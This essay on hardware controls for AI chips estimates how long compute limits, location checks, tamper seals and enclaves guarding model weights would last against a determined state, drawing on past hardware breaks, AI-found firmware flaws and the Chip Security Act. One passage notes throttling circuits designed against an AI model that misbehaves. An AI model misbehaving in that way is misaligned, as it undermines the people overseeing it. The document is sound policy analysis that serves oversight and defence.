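| FlexHEG built into new chips | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
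| FlexHEG through firmware or added parts | 2 to 4 years, if integration is straightforward | Included in the development time | Petrie and Aarne |

Metering would spread slowly because new chips have to replace the old ones. If a leading chipmaker started work on it at the end of 2026, the CNAS figures imply that it would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Controls delivered through firmware or added parts could arrive sooner because they work on existing chips. Offline licensing in firmware would be the quickest, but it would protect least against an owner with a laboratory.

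Some parts of these designs have been prototyped. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that uses detailed measurements of a chip's power consumption. These measurements can help identify the type of work the chip is doing and are hard to falsify without physically changing the hardware, but measuring power does not test whether an enclosure can protect the chip.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton designed circuits that slow AI work by restricting a GPU's access to its own fast memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting one memory-access resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 percent. The circuits would add fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, a negligible number for a chip. They could serve as the throttle in a licensing scheme, but the researchers are mainly concerned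 with an AI model that misbehaves, and they assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware, even with physical access to it.

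## An estimate of how long controls would last

No compute limit for AI chips has faced a determined attacker in public, so an estimate of how long one would last has to come from comparable products. The table lists the main cases in order of how long they lasted, measured from the date each product went on sale to its first public break.

| Protection | On sale | First public break | Months between | Could an update fix it? |
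|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia mining limiter, first version | February 2021 | March 2021 | 0.6 | No, only new cards |
| RP2350, original | August 2024 | December 2024 | 5 | In part; two flaws needed a new chip |
| AMD SEV | June 2017 | 2018 | About 12 | No |
| Nvidia mining limiter, second version | May 2021 | May 2022 (in part from August 2021) | 12 | No fix known |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 | No |
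| RP2350, A4 version | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 | No fix known |
| Intel TDX | 2023 | October 2025 | About 28 | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | March 2021 | November 2023 | 32 | Yes |
| Intel SGX | 2015 | 2018 | About 36 | Largely |
| Nvidia confidential computing, GPU only | 2023 | None by December 2026 | 41 so far | |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | 148 | No |

The table counts TDX and Nvidia's H100 from mid-2023 because *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, cites documentation from that year for both. It leaves out SEV-ES, which ran on the same chips as SEV and had little software to attack until late 2020. It also leaves out the PlayStation 5 and the Switch 2 because hackers broke them in stages that are hard to date.

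A result that broke several products counts once. TEE.fail defeated TDX and also got unprotected work past the checks on Nvidia GPUs, but it counts only against TDX because nothing in the GPU failed.

Updates repaired all or most of the damage in only two of the ten breaks, those of SGX and SEV-SNP. Both protections depend heavily on microcode.

### What the short-lived and long-lived locks had in common

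Most of the locks that were broken within about a year had attackers with a strong motive from the start. Miners could double their income, Switch owners could copy games, and Raspberry Pi offered a cash prize. For the mining limiter and the Switch, a single bypass could also cheaply open every device of the same version.

An older set of cases suggests that motive matters about as much as engineering. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, December 2010) lists how long hackers took to open a dozen locked devices, mostly games consoles and Apple products. The times ranged from one day for the first iPad to four years for Sony's PlayStation 3. *Playstation 3 Hacking*, an essay on the same list, finds a fairly clear correlation between the quality of a device's security and how long it lasted, with two exceptions. One was Nintendo's GameCube, which had weak security but lasted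 a year because much of the hacking community was busy with the more powerful Xbox.

The other exception was the PlayStation 3, which Sony had sold with an option to install Linux. Sony dropped the option from a new model in September 2009 and from existing consoles the following April. By August 2010 a company had announced a device that unlocked the console. The PlayStation 3 thus lasted about 12 months from when Sony first dropped Linux, a figure bushing and colleagues give beside the four years. Some readers of the essay disagreed about the motive; they thought most console hackers had wanted pirated games all along, and that a commercial device would have taken longer than a few months to develop.

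There was little demand for a way to break the Xbox One, and it had very little code to attack. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the executable part of its boot ROM at about 19 kilobytes and describes automated test campaigns that involved millions of restarts. SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX each lasted two to three years. They are much more complicated than a boot ROM, but their attackers were mostly academics who had to develop new methods first and gained little beyond a publication.

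### A break rate and a median life

The following calculation is original to this reference. It assumes that an unbroken product has the same chance of being broken each month. The break rate is then the number of first breaks divided by the total months of exposure. Products that nobody has broken add months to the total but no breaks, so leaving them out would make protections look weaker than they are.

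If the rate is *r* per month, the share of products still unbroken after *t* months is e^(−*rt*). That share falls to one half when *rt* is about 0.69, so the median life is about 0.69/*r* months.

The eleven products in the table had ten breaks in 342 months of combined exposure, which gives a rate of 0.029 breaks per month and a median life of 24 months. The Xbox One accounts for more than two fifths of the exposure, and without it the median falls to 15 months.

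| Products counted | Breaks | Months of exposure | Breaks per month | Median life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 10 | 342 | 0.029 | 24 months |
| All except the Xbox One | 9 | 194 | 0.046 | 15 months |
| SGX, SEV, SEV-SNP, TDX and Nvidia's GPUs | 4 | 149 | 0.027 | 26 months |
| Limiters, Switch and both RP2350 versions | 5 | 45 | 0.112 | 6 months |
| The older devices listed in 2010 | 12 | 101 | 0.119 | 6 months |

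The last row leaves out the PlayStation 2, which has no date in the list, and counts the PlayStation 3 at its full four years. It shares no products with the row above it, but their medians are close. Both rows cover locks meant to restrain a device's owner, as a compute limit would. Adding the Xbox One to the first of these groups raises its median from 6 months to 22, so whether such locks look weak or fairly durable depends largely on a single console.

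If controls on AI chips were broken at the same rate as those on all eleven products, a control would have a 35 percent chance of lasting a chip's three-year working life without a public break. If the Xbox One were excluded from the rate, the chance would be 19 percent.

### Why these figures could be wrong

Because the estimate is based on only ten breaks, chance alone would leave the 24-month median uncertain by a factor of about two, even if every other assumption were right. The true median could be anywhere from one to four years.

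The cases are also not a random sample. They are well known mostly because somebody broke the protections, so they make protections in general look shorter-lived than they are. The effective number of cases is also smaller than eleven, because they are not independent. AMD made the processors for both SEV and the Xbox One, Nvidia made both the mining limiter and the Switch's chip, and some of the same researchers attacked several of the enclaves.

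The breaks also differ in severity. A reader of *Playstation 3 Hacking* objected that its list mixed flaws a vendor could patch with ones that destroyed a console's whole chain of trust. The same objection applies here, because these breaks include both CacheWarp, which had a microcode fix within the day, and the Switch's permanent flaw.

A constant monthly rate is a simplification. SEV-SNP went 32 months without a public break and then had five in just over a year, starting in October 2025. Once researchers have the tools and a first success, the next break usually takes less time, so a median based on first breaks is of little use for estimating how long a repaired product will last.

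The largest error probably comes from dating a break by when it became public. Ars Technica's *Microsoft’s Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (2026) reports that Secure Boot, the standard meant to stop a computer from starting with untrusted software, had been trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. The security firm ESET found 11 old, defective start-up programs that still carried Microsoft's signature. An estimate based on the publication date would have given Secure Boot a life of about 14 years, but it lasted about one. AMD's microcode signing flaw was also present before it became public, since SEV-SNP already had it when it went on sale.

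The calculation leaves out sealed bank modules because their users want them to work, but they provide a useful check. Anderson and his students attacked the enclosure of IBM's 4758 module from 2000 to 2005, about 60 months, without a known success. An enclosure with a median life of only 14 months would still have a 5 percent chance of surviving that long, so this result rules out little besides very weak enclosures.

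### How patch delays add up

A first break need not end a protection if the vendor can repair it. How well the protection holds then depends on how much of the time a machine has a known flaw and no fix.

Suppose researchers publish two breaks a year and each fix takes 52 days to become available, the median that van Schaik and colleagues measured for SGX. If the 52-day periods do not overlap, the machine is exposed for 104 days a year, or about 28 percent of the time. If the breaks come at random, some periods overlap and the figure is about 25 percent.

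Two breaks a year is a reasonable assumption for SGX. The survey by van Schaik and colleagues lists nine groups of attacks that Intel accepted as in scope and that affected Skylake processors between 2018 and 2023, an average of one and a half a year. Three appeared in each of 2019 and 2020. At three a year, the exposure would be 43 percent.

The manufacturer makes an even larger difference. With two breaks a year, a machine from HP, whose median delay was 25 days, would be exposed 14 percent of the time. One from Lenovo, at 125 days, would be exposed 68 percent of the time.

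A developer can avoid most of this exposure by sending weights only to patched machines, but the machines are then unusable for the same 28 percent of the time. A regulator who refuses to license unpatched chips faces the same trade-off. If the regulator licenses them, each gap gives an owner 52 days of unrestricted computing, almost as long as the 54-day stretch of Llama 3's training during which Meta counted hardware failures.

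These percentages cover only the time after publication, so they exclude any use of a flaw during the embargo. However, gaps should be shorter on newer Intel servers, and AMD has often released fixes before publication.

The example also assumes that a patch restores trust. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root seed behind the attestation key on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors. An attacker who kept such a seed might also be able to sign reports for the patched version, in which case no patch would restore trust.

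### What it costs to open 100,000 chips

A state that wants to escape a compute limit has to remove it from many chips, so the cost per chip can matter more than the date of the first break. If a state has 100,000 AI chips worth $30,000 each, and removing the limit takes $1,000 of skilled work per chip, the work would cost $100 million, or about 3 percent of the chips' $3 billion value.

Few buyers who had already paid $3 billion for chips would find that cost prohibitive. Ansari's argument that such work is economically implausible on thousands of chips holds only if the cost per chip is much higher. At $30,000 per chip, for example, the work would cost the state as much as the chips themselves.

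If the procedure ruined one chip in ten, the state would lose $300 million of hardware, three times the cost of the labour. A design that destroys the chip when someone makes a mistake therefore makes the attack more expensive, even if a careful laboratory can eventually defeat it.

Time is another constraint. If one technician can treat one chip a day, a team of 100, the size of an OC4 operation, would need about four years to treat 100,000 chips, by which time the chips would be obsolete. A team of 1,000, the size of an OC5 operation, would need about five months.

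This estimate does not apply if all the chips accept licences signed with a single key. A state that stole the key could unlock 100,000 chips for little more than the cost of the theft, and the same key would work on the next 100,000. A firmware flaw that owners could exploit by downloading a file would have nearly the same effect. Splitting the chips into ten batches with different keys would force the thief to steal ten keys, but that might not be much harder if all ten were kept in the same building.

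### AI that finds flaws in hardware

Most of the cases in the table date from before AI could do much of this work. In 2026, AI systems began to find serious flaws in the code that computers and chips run at startup.

The clearest example is a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use to build this start-up firmware. Its maintainers disclosed the flaw in October 2026. An attacker who could reach a machine over the network during start-up could use it to run code before the operating system loaded, and Google used it to get past Secure Boot in laboratory tests. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google found the flaw in May with a system built on its Gemini models. An unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September, working from the code alone.

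Human reviewers had missed this flaw since April 2008, and then two companies found it separately within about four months. A state with comparable models could have found it in the same period, before any fix existed. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines, and at the start of December server makers were still releasing it one server model at a time. However, this was an easier target than a well-guarded boot ROM, because that part of EDK II had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

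*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on code closer to what an AI chip control would use. The code came from three open-source roots of trust, the parts of a system that check its software at start-up and sign its attestation reports. One, Caliptra, is for data-centre chips, and another, OpenTitan, is in Chromebooks. Some agents searched the code for flaws, others tried to reject the findings, and another wrote tests to reproduce those that remained. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown bugs relevant to security.

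The choice of targets matters because, as Ansari notes, FlexHEG's designers recommend Caliptra or OpenTitan as a basis for their guarantee processor. The scans were also cheap enough that even a hobbyist at RAND's OC1 level could afford several. A scan of one part of Caliptra's firmware cost $180 on average with one of Google's models, $31 with another and about $8 with a model from Anthropic.

The number 64 overstates the danger somewhat. It can include the same bug more than once, because the researchers counted findings from repeated scans separately. It also includes missing safeguards that would matter only to someone who could already mount a physical attack. Nobody demonstrated an attack on a deployed chip.

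The agents also missed many bugs. MacDonald and colleagues tested them on 34 bugs that Caliptra's maintainers had fixed after the models' training data ended. The agents found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. They found none of the seven that concerned hardening against leaks and similar weaknesses with either model. But an attacker can scan again and may find problems the first scan missed. Across five scans with the same model, 16 of the 25 distinct problems appeared in only one scan.

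Keeping the code secret offers less protection than it used to. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes AI agents that found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows services and drivers without the source code. Microsoft paid $203,000 in rewards for these findings. *ProcReverser* (2026) uses a team of agents to study the internal workings of processors whose designs are not public.

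Defenders can use the same tools before attackers do. Three root-of-trust projects already run MJOLNIR on proposed code changes, and it checked more than 800 in four months. A chipmaker that scans its design before manufacture can remove flaws that would otherwise be permanent. That could make the next generation of chips safer, but it does nothing for chips already sold, where AI mainly helps the attacker. These tools analyze code, and MJOLNIR did not attempt physical attacks. There is much less evidence that AI speeds up laboratory work on chips.

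### Adjusting for a state that uses AI

The median life of 15 to 24 months is based on public attacks, mostly by small groups. A state would have a stronger motive, more people and perhaps stolen design files. The PlayStation 3's protections lasted four years from launch but only one year from the removal of Linux, which gave attackers a motive, so the difference is a rough idea of the effect of motive alone. It seems reasonable to assume that a state would find breaks two to four times as fast as the public record suggests.

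For AI, a factor of one to two seems reasonable. A factor of one would mean that defenders gain as much as attackers. Two is close to the improvement MacDonald and colleagues saw when they changed models, from 10 known bugs to 17. That figure could easily be too low for firmware, given how quickly two companies found an 18-year-old flaw, and too high for attacks that need a laser.

Together, the two factors multiply the break rate by between two and eight. The 24-month median divided by two is 12 months, and the 15-month median divided by eight is about two. A state that made it a priority could therefore break a typical new protection in 2 to 12 months. These are medians, so half of such protections would last longer. The factors are judgments, and readers who doubt them can substitute their own.

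An exceptionally good design could last much longer. Dividing the Xbox One's 148 months by the same factors gives a life of about 18 months to six years. That range is based on a single product, and demand for breaking it was unusually low, so the range is better treated as what the best engineering might achieve than as a forecast.

### Ranges for compute limits

Whether a compute limit lasts for most of a chip's working life depends mainly on whether a bypass spreads as software or needs work on every chip.

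| Type of limit | Attacker | Time until most of 100,000 chips could be free |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, or a key that all chips share | State-level, OC4 or OC5 | 2 to 12 months |
| Physical work needed on each chip | OC5 | 7 to 17 months |
| Physical work needed on each chip | OC4 | Longer than the chips' working life |

Once attackers break a firmware limit, it is effectively gone unless the regulator can force an update. A limit that failed after 12 months would leave the chips unrestricted for the remaining two thirds of their lives. Expiring licences could shorten that period to the length of a licence plus the delay in patching the flaw, unless the flaw was in the licence check itself.

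The other two rows add the time needed to treat the chips to the time needed to find a break. An OC5 operation would need 2 to 12 months to find a break and about five more to treat the chips. An OC4 operation would run out of money before it finished, because its $10 million would free only 10,000 chips at $1,000 each. A limit that forced an attacker to work on each chip could therefore hold against a leading state's routine operations but fail against a top-priority one.

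These figures assume that the state starts when the chips go on sale and already has all 100,000. They also depend heavily on the assumption that each chip takes $1,000 and one day. If better equipment cut both by 90%, an OC4 team could finish the work in about five months and within its budget.

### Ranges for model weights

An attacker needs to steal model weights only once, so neither the number of machines nor the cost per machine protects them much. For weights on current Intel or AMD servers in a hostile state's own building, the estimate is zero months, because the DDRop attack already works on up-to-date machines and microcode updates cannot change their memory encryption.

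The estimate for a new design that covered physical attacks would start with the general range of 2 to 12 months. At the top of that range, the weights would have a 50 percent chance of staying secret for one year and about a 12 percent chance for three. At the bottom, their chance of staying secret for a year would be under 2 percent. A sealed device as good as the Xbox One might hold for 18 months to six years, but nobody has built one for AI chips.

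Weights are safer in a data centre guarded by the developer or a trusted cloud company. A state would still need a working break, which would take the same estimated 2 to 12 months, but it would also have to get into the host's systems or recruit an insider. That second step could take years or never succeed, so 2 to 12 months is closer to a minimum in this case. The estimate does not cover a thief who copies the weights before they reach the protected machine.

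## What the estimate means for policy

A control that a leading state could remove within a year is too weak for some policies and good enough for others, depending largely on what happens when it fails. If a location check fails, officials lose track of some chips, but they already don't know where most chips are. The loss is permanent if an enclave fails in a hostile state's data centre, because the attacker keeps the model's weights.

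### Location checks and smuggled chips

Export enforcement requires the least from the hardware, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, only has to learn that a chip has been smuggled, not stop it from working. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, saying that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. It also cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

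Hardly anyone now disputes that restricted AI chips still reach China. In September 2026 the research group C4ADS (2026) mapped routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

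The leading proposal is a ping-based location check. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip, or 150 if the owner had a link at the full speed of light. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

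A chip's owner can add delay to make the chip look farther away than it is, but cannot remove delay to make it look closer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours delay-based checks for this reason. They are much less precise than GPS, but they are harder to fake and precise enough for export enforcement. Detours and queues in ordinary internet traffic also add delay. Five extra milliseconds can make an honest owner's chip look up to 500 kilometres farther away, so landmarks need to be fairly close to the chips they check.

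*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares such checks with the alternatives on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen prefer a centralised ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. They found it more robust than other ways of locating chips, inventory software, and inspections by post or video. It also costs less than physical inspection as the number of chips grows.

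They conclude that location checks would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. They also warn that the checks have significant shortcomings, which they think have received too little attention.

A ping can show where a chip is but not where it is supposed to be, and each resale can introduce errors into the records. CSET therefore recommends that a single body track every chip's intended location across resales, and that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

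The hardware mainly has to keep the private key inside the chip, so that no other computer can respond in the chip's place. If extracting the key from a $30,000 chip cost $1,000, many smugglers would pay. But none of the memory-interposer attacks obtained a key from a GPU, and most smugglers have no chip laboratory. The protection could last for years against them, even if a state could defeat it much sooner. The risk is that a state would extract keys for the smugglers.

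Disconnecting the chip is much easier. If a data centre blocks outside connections, a smuggled chip inside it stops responding, and that is all the regulator learns. Legally held chips also stop responding when they break, sit in storage or work on isolated networks. If BIS monitored a million chips and 1 percent did not respond in a given month, it would have 10,000 leads. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as so constrained that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible. Without more inspectors, BIS would leave much of this information unused.

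The check also can't show who is using a chip. As Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out, a GPU in Singapore might be doing cloud work for an American firm, or a middleman linked to China might be using it to train models. This objection seems stronger to me than the article's claim that tracking is infeasible at scale. Huang told the senators that knowing the end users was "a real problem", because they are often his customers' customers.

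### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes it as bipartisan. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), the Senate's leaders planned in July to attach the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Beijing objected, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the move a new escalation in the two countries' technology rivalry.

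Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, endorsed the three bills after previously not backing them, according to a Politico report of 3 December relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. By 4 December Congress had not released the final package, so the final votes on the Act were still to come. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

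The Chip Security Act may not lead to any new hardware. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who admits to having no legal experience, quotes the text that the House committee passed in March. That text defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware or periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and ping-based checks are only one option.

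The deadlines are long compared with the life of a chip:

| Step in the March 2026 text | Deadline | If the Act became law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a basic security mechanism | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | Up to two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

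The original bill set the first deadline at 180 days. A chip sold in early 2027 would reach the end of its three-year working life before the last deadline. The deadlines are upper limits, and Rehman wants Commerce to move faster.

Rehman also points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits when it should require random ones, because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June could matter more. The March text requires a rule that makes companies tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but under the amendment the rule only "may include" this requirement. If that wording became law, Commerce could require location checks without requiring anyone to report a failed one, and BIS would lose many of the leads that make the checks useful.

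### What the industry said in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill and has designed chips himself, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course" the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review.

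Foster has an interest in the bill. He said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and he did not ask why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But its announcement on 30 November, 18 days after the interview, supports him. Nvidia said it would oversee more strictly how customers use its technology, and cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each chip is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its records feed BIS audits.

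That makes it hard to call basic location reports "infeasible", though it is still fair to call them "untested" when the customer is trying to cheat. Fleet Intelligence works on the chips of customers who agree to run it. Huang told the senators that some customers and countries might not accept it, and those are probably the ones BIS would most like to check.

The Center for AI Safety has a good answer to the complaint that location checks are spyware. It argues that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not reveal what models the chip trains or what data it processes. Chip operators already collect more sensitive information, such as each GPU's power use and temperature.

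### Seals and inspectors under a treaty

A treaty between rivals would have to work against a state that owns the chips, and perhaps the factory that made them. Against such a state, Ansari and CNAS would settle for tamper evidence backed by inspections, as in nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts seals on containers and equipment, and some of its metal seals have random scratches inside that inspectors photograph before use and check against the photographs afterwards.

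This works only if inspectors notice the tampering. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos, and later at Argonne National Laboratory, that tested more than 200 kinds of seal, including some used for nuclear safeguards. To defeat a seal, the team had to open and reclose it, or replace it with a copy, without leaving signs that the usual inspection would catch. One practised person could typically do this in about a minute with cheap tools. The team also found that inspectors were better at spotting tampering when shown how attacks on their particular seals worked.

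These results cover seals as people commonly used them. A well-designed chip enclosure should be much harder to open and reseal, but a state would also have far more than a minute to do it. The results don't give the share of tampered chips that a trained inspector would miss, so it helps to try several values for that share.

The table shows the chance that inspectors would catch at least one altered chip if they examined 300 chips at random in a country with 100,000 declared chips.

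| Chance of recognising an altered chip | 1,000 chips altered | 20,000 chips altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 95 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 10 percent | 26 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 1 percent | 3 percent | 45 percent |

Inspectors who miss nine altered chips in ten would still almost certainly detect large-scale tampering. A team of 1,000 technicians, each altering one chip a day, would get through about 20,000 in a month, so monthly inspections should expose the work long before it was finished. In a treaty, a per-chip obstacle is most useful for giving inspectors time, even if it can't stop the state.

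The calculation assumes that each altered chip gives inspectors a separate chance to detect tampering. If the state had a method that left no visible trace, examining more chips would not help. Checking the seals would also not detect software attacks or chips that the country never declared.

Inspections would also have to be frequent and unannounced, because a yearly inspection could arrive after a forbidden training run was over. A large cluster can do a lot of training in less than two months, as a 54-day stretch of Llama 3's training shows. For nuclear material that could go almost directly into a weapon, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month. The treaty would also need a response that would still be effective after a violation.

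I think tamper evidence is enough for a treaty that limits large clusters, if both sides accept inspections for tampering, but not for one that relies on a few critical devices. A state could concentrate its best people on tampering with those devices, and inspectors might have only one chance to notice it.

### Enclaves as one layer around model weights

RAND's 2024 report on model weights sets out five security levels that match its five levels of attacker, OC1 to OC5. A company at security level 4 should be able to stop most OC4 operations, which are the routine work of leading state groups. Level 5 is meant to stop most OC5 operations, which are a state's top priorities.

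RAND includes confidential computing at levels 4 and 5 but does not rely on it alone. It is one of four independent layers of protection at level 4, and RAND calls for eight at level 5. This fits the record of SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX, which have all been publicly broken.

Several layers would protect weights much better than one. A new design at the better end of the estimated range would have a 50 percent chance of keeping weights secret for a year against a determined state. If a company had four layers, each this good, and the state had to defeat all of them, the chance of losing the weights within the year would be about 6 percent. With eight layers, it would be 0.4 percent.

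Those figures hold only if the layers are independent, which is hard to achieve. A technician who works in the server room is past the guards and can fit a memory interposer, so one recruit would defeat two layers. A GPU's protection depends on the host processor's, so counting them as two layers would also be a mistake.

A better second layer would still work after the enclave failed. For example, a simple device on the building's only outside connection could cap how fast data leaves. At 10 kilobytes a second, copying out a 140-gigabyte model would take more than five months, even for an intruder with full control of the servers. The cap would also limit how many customers the model could serve, and it would not stop someone from carrying out a disk.

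In 2024, RAND thought level 5 security was out of companies' reach. The SL5 standard of 2026, named after that level, tries to give companies a definite target. A server with confidential computing switched on clearly falls far short of it.

An enclave's usefulness depends most on who owns the data centre. In one that the developer guards, an enclave adds a useful layer of security against hackers and can limit what dishonest staff can do. In a hostile state's data centre, the state controls most of the other layers, and the estimated life of today's enclaves is zero. A developer who wants customers in such a country could let them query the model over the internet and keep the weights in its home country.

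A hospital in a friendly country falls between these two cases. The developer might accept the risk for an older model whose weights would be worth little to a thief in a year, because commercial value fades quickly when better models keep arriving. The danger from misuse may last longer, because a stolen model remains just as capable.

### Off-switches on exported chips

Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act. In 2025 he told Reuters he was planning a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. In a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, he proposed time-limited licences and international cooperation on licensing GPUs (Foster, 2025). In November 2026 he said he would introduce a licensing bill in the new year.

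Hardware controls are attractive because smuggled chips would stop working when their licences expired, so enforcement would no longer depend on a few overworked inspectors. This could work well against ordinary smugglers. It would probably delay a state's top-priority operation by 2 to 17 months, depending on whether the state could remove the limit with software or had to work on each chip.

That delay has drawbacks. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) pointed out that when a server farm blocks remote connections, a control on its chips must either do nothing or disable them. An owner can defeat the first kind of control by unplugging the network cable. The second kind lets an attacker shut down a data centre by interrupting the supply of licences.

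If chips need a new licence every week, an attacker could shut them down by blocking renewals for a week, without breaking any chip. The target might be an ally's hospitals or banks. Longer licences would reduce this danger, but they would also give smugglers more time before their chips stop working.

An off-switch would also sometimes stop honest owners' chips by mistake. Suppose each chip had a one in 100,000 chance per day of wrongly rejecting a valid licence. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would happen about once a day, and a single failure can interrupt a whole training run. This makes the industry's worry about untested requirements much more serious for an off-switch than for a location check, which can be wrong without stopping anyone's work.

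Hardware controls could also reduce trust in the chips. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company strongly denies, according to The Decoder. Advocates of the Chip Security Act can reply that location checks are neither a backdoor nor an off-switch. That reply would no longer work if Congress later required an off-switch in the same chips, and customers who had accepted the location checks might feel misled.

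Buyers who distrust American chips may switch to other suppliers. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports Huang's argument that restrictions could help Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, build a protected market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees and thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips at all.

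An off-switch may have little effect on demand in China itself. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the American decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips there did not appear to be altering China's push to develop its own AI hardware. If easier access to American chips didn't slow that push, adding an off-switch is less likely to speed it up. And if Congress bans sales of the best chips to China, the only ones there with an off-switch will be smuggled. The customers who could be lost are mainly in third countries, which can choose between suppliers and may not want a foreign government to be able to stop their computers.

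Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, has urged caution about hardware-enabled mechanisms for several years. He has stressed that owners may circumvent them, that new features take years to reach most of the chips in use, and that governments should compare them with simpler tools. One simpler tool is cloud access. A foreign customer who rents chips in an American data centre cannot take the hardware apart, and the provider can end the service the same day. Customers can still hide who they are, but renting gives the supplier most of the control that an off-switch is meant to provide, without adding one to every exported chip.

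On this evidence I would not require an off-switch on all exported chips now. The firmware version might last less than a year against the states that matter most, but the loss of trust and the new way to attack customers would remain for as long as the chips were in use. The case is better for a pilot with willing buyers, who might accept expiring licences in return for chips they could not otherwise get.

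### When a control that lasts a few years is worth having

For a temporary control to help, the most important condition is that governments add it to a policy they would have followed anyway. Suppose the United States would sell 100,000 chips to a country with or without a compute limit. If the limit fails after a year, it has still restricted the buyer for that year. But if the United States sold the chips only because of the limit, the buyer then gets two years of unrestricted computing that it would never have had. Controls that lead officials to approve riskier sales can therefore do harm even if they work for a while.

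Someone also has to find out when the control fails and be able to respond. If a bypass stays secret, the government may keep approving sales because of a limit that no longer works. It would be safer to treat each control as broken after a set period, for example 12 months after launch for a firmware limit, unless new testing gives a reason to extend it.

A year's delay is worth a lot if the time is used to negotiate a treaty, train inspectors or bring a better-protected chip to market, and much less if everyone simply waits. A control that lasts as long as one generation of chips can be renewed indefinitely, provided that the maker fixes the old flaws and the buyer still needs the new chips because it cannot make its own.
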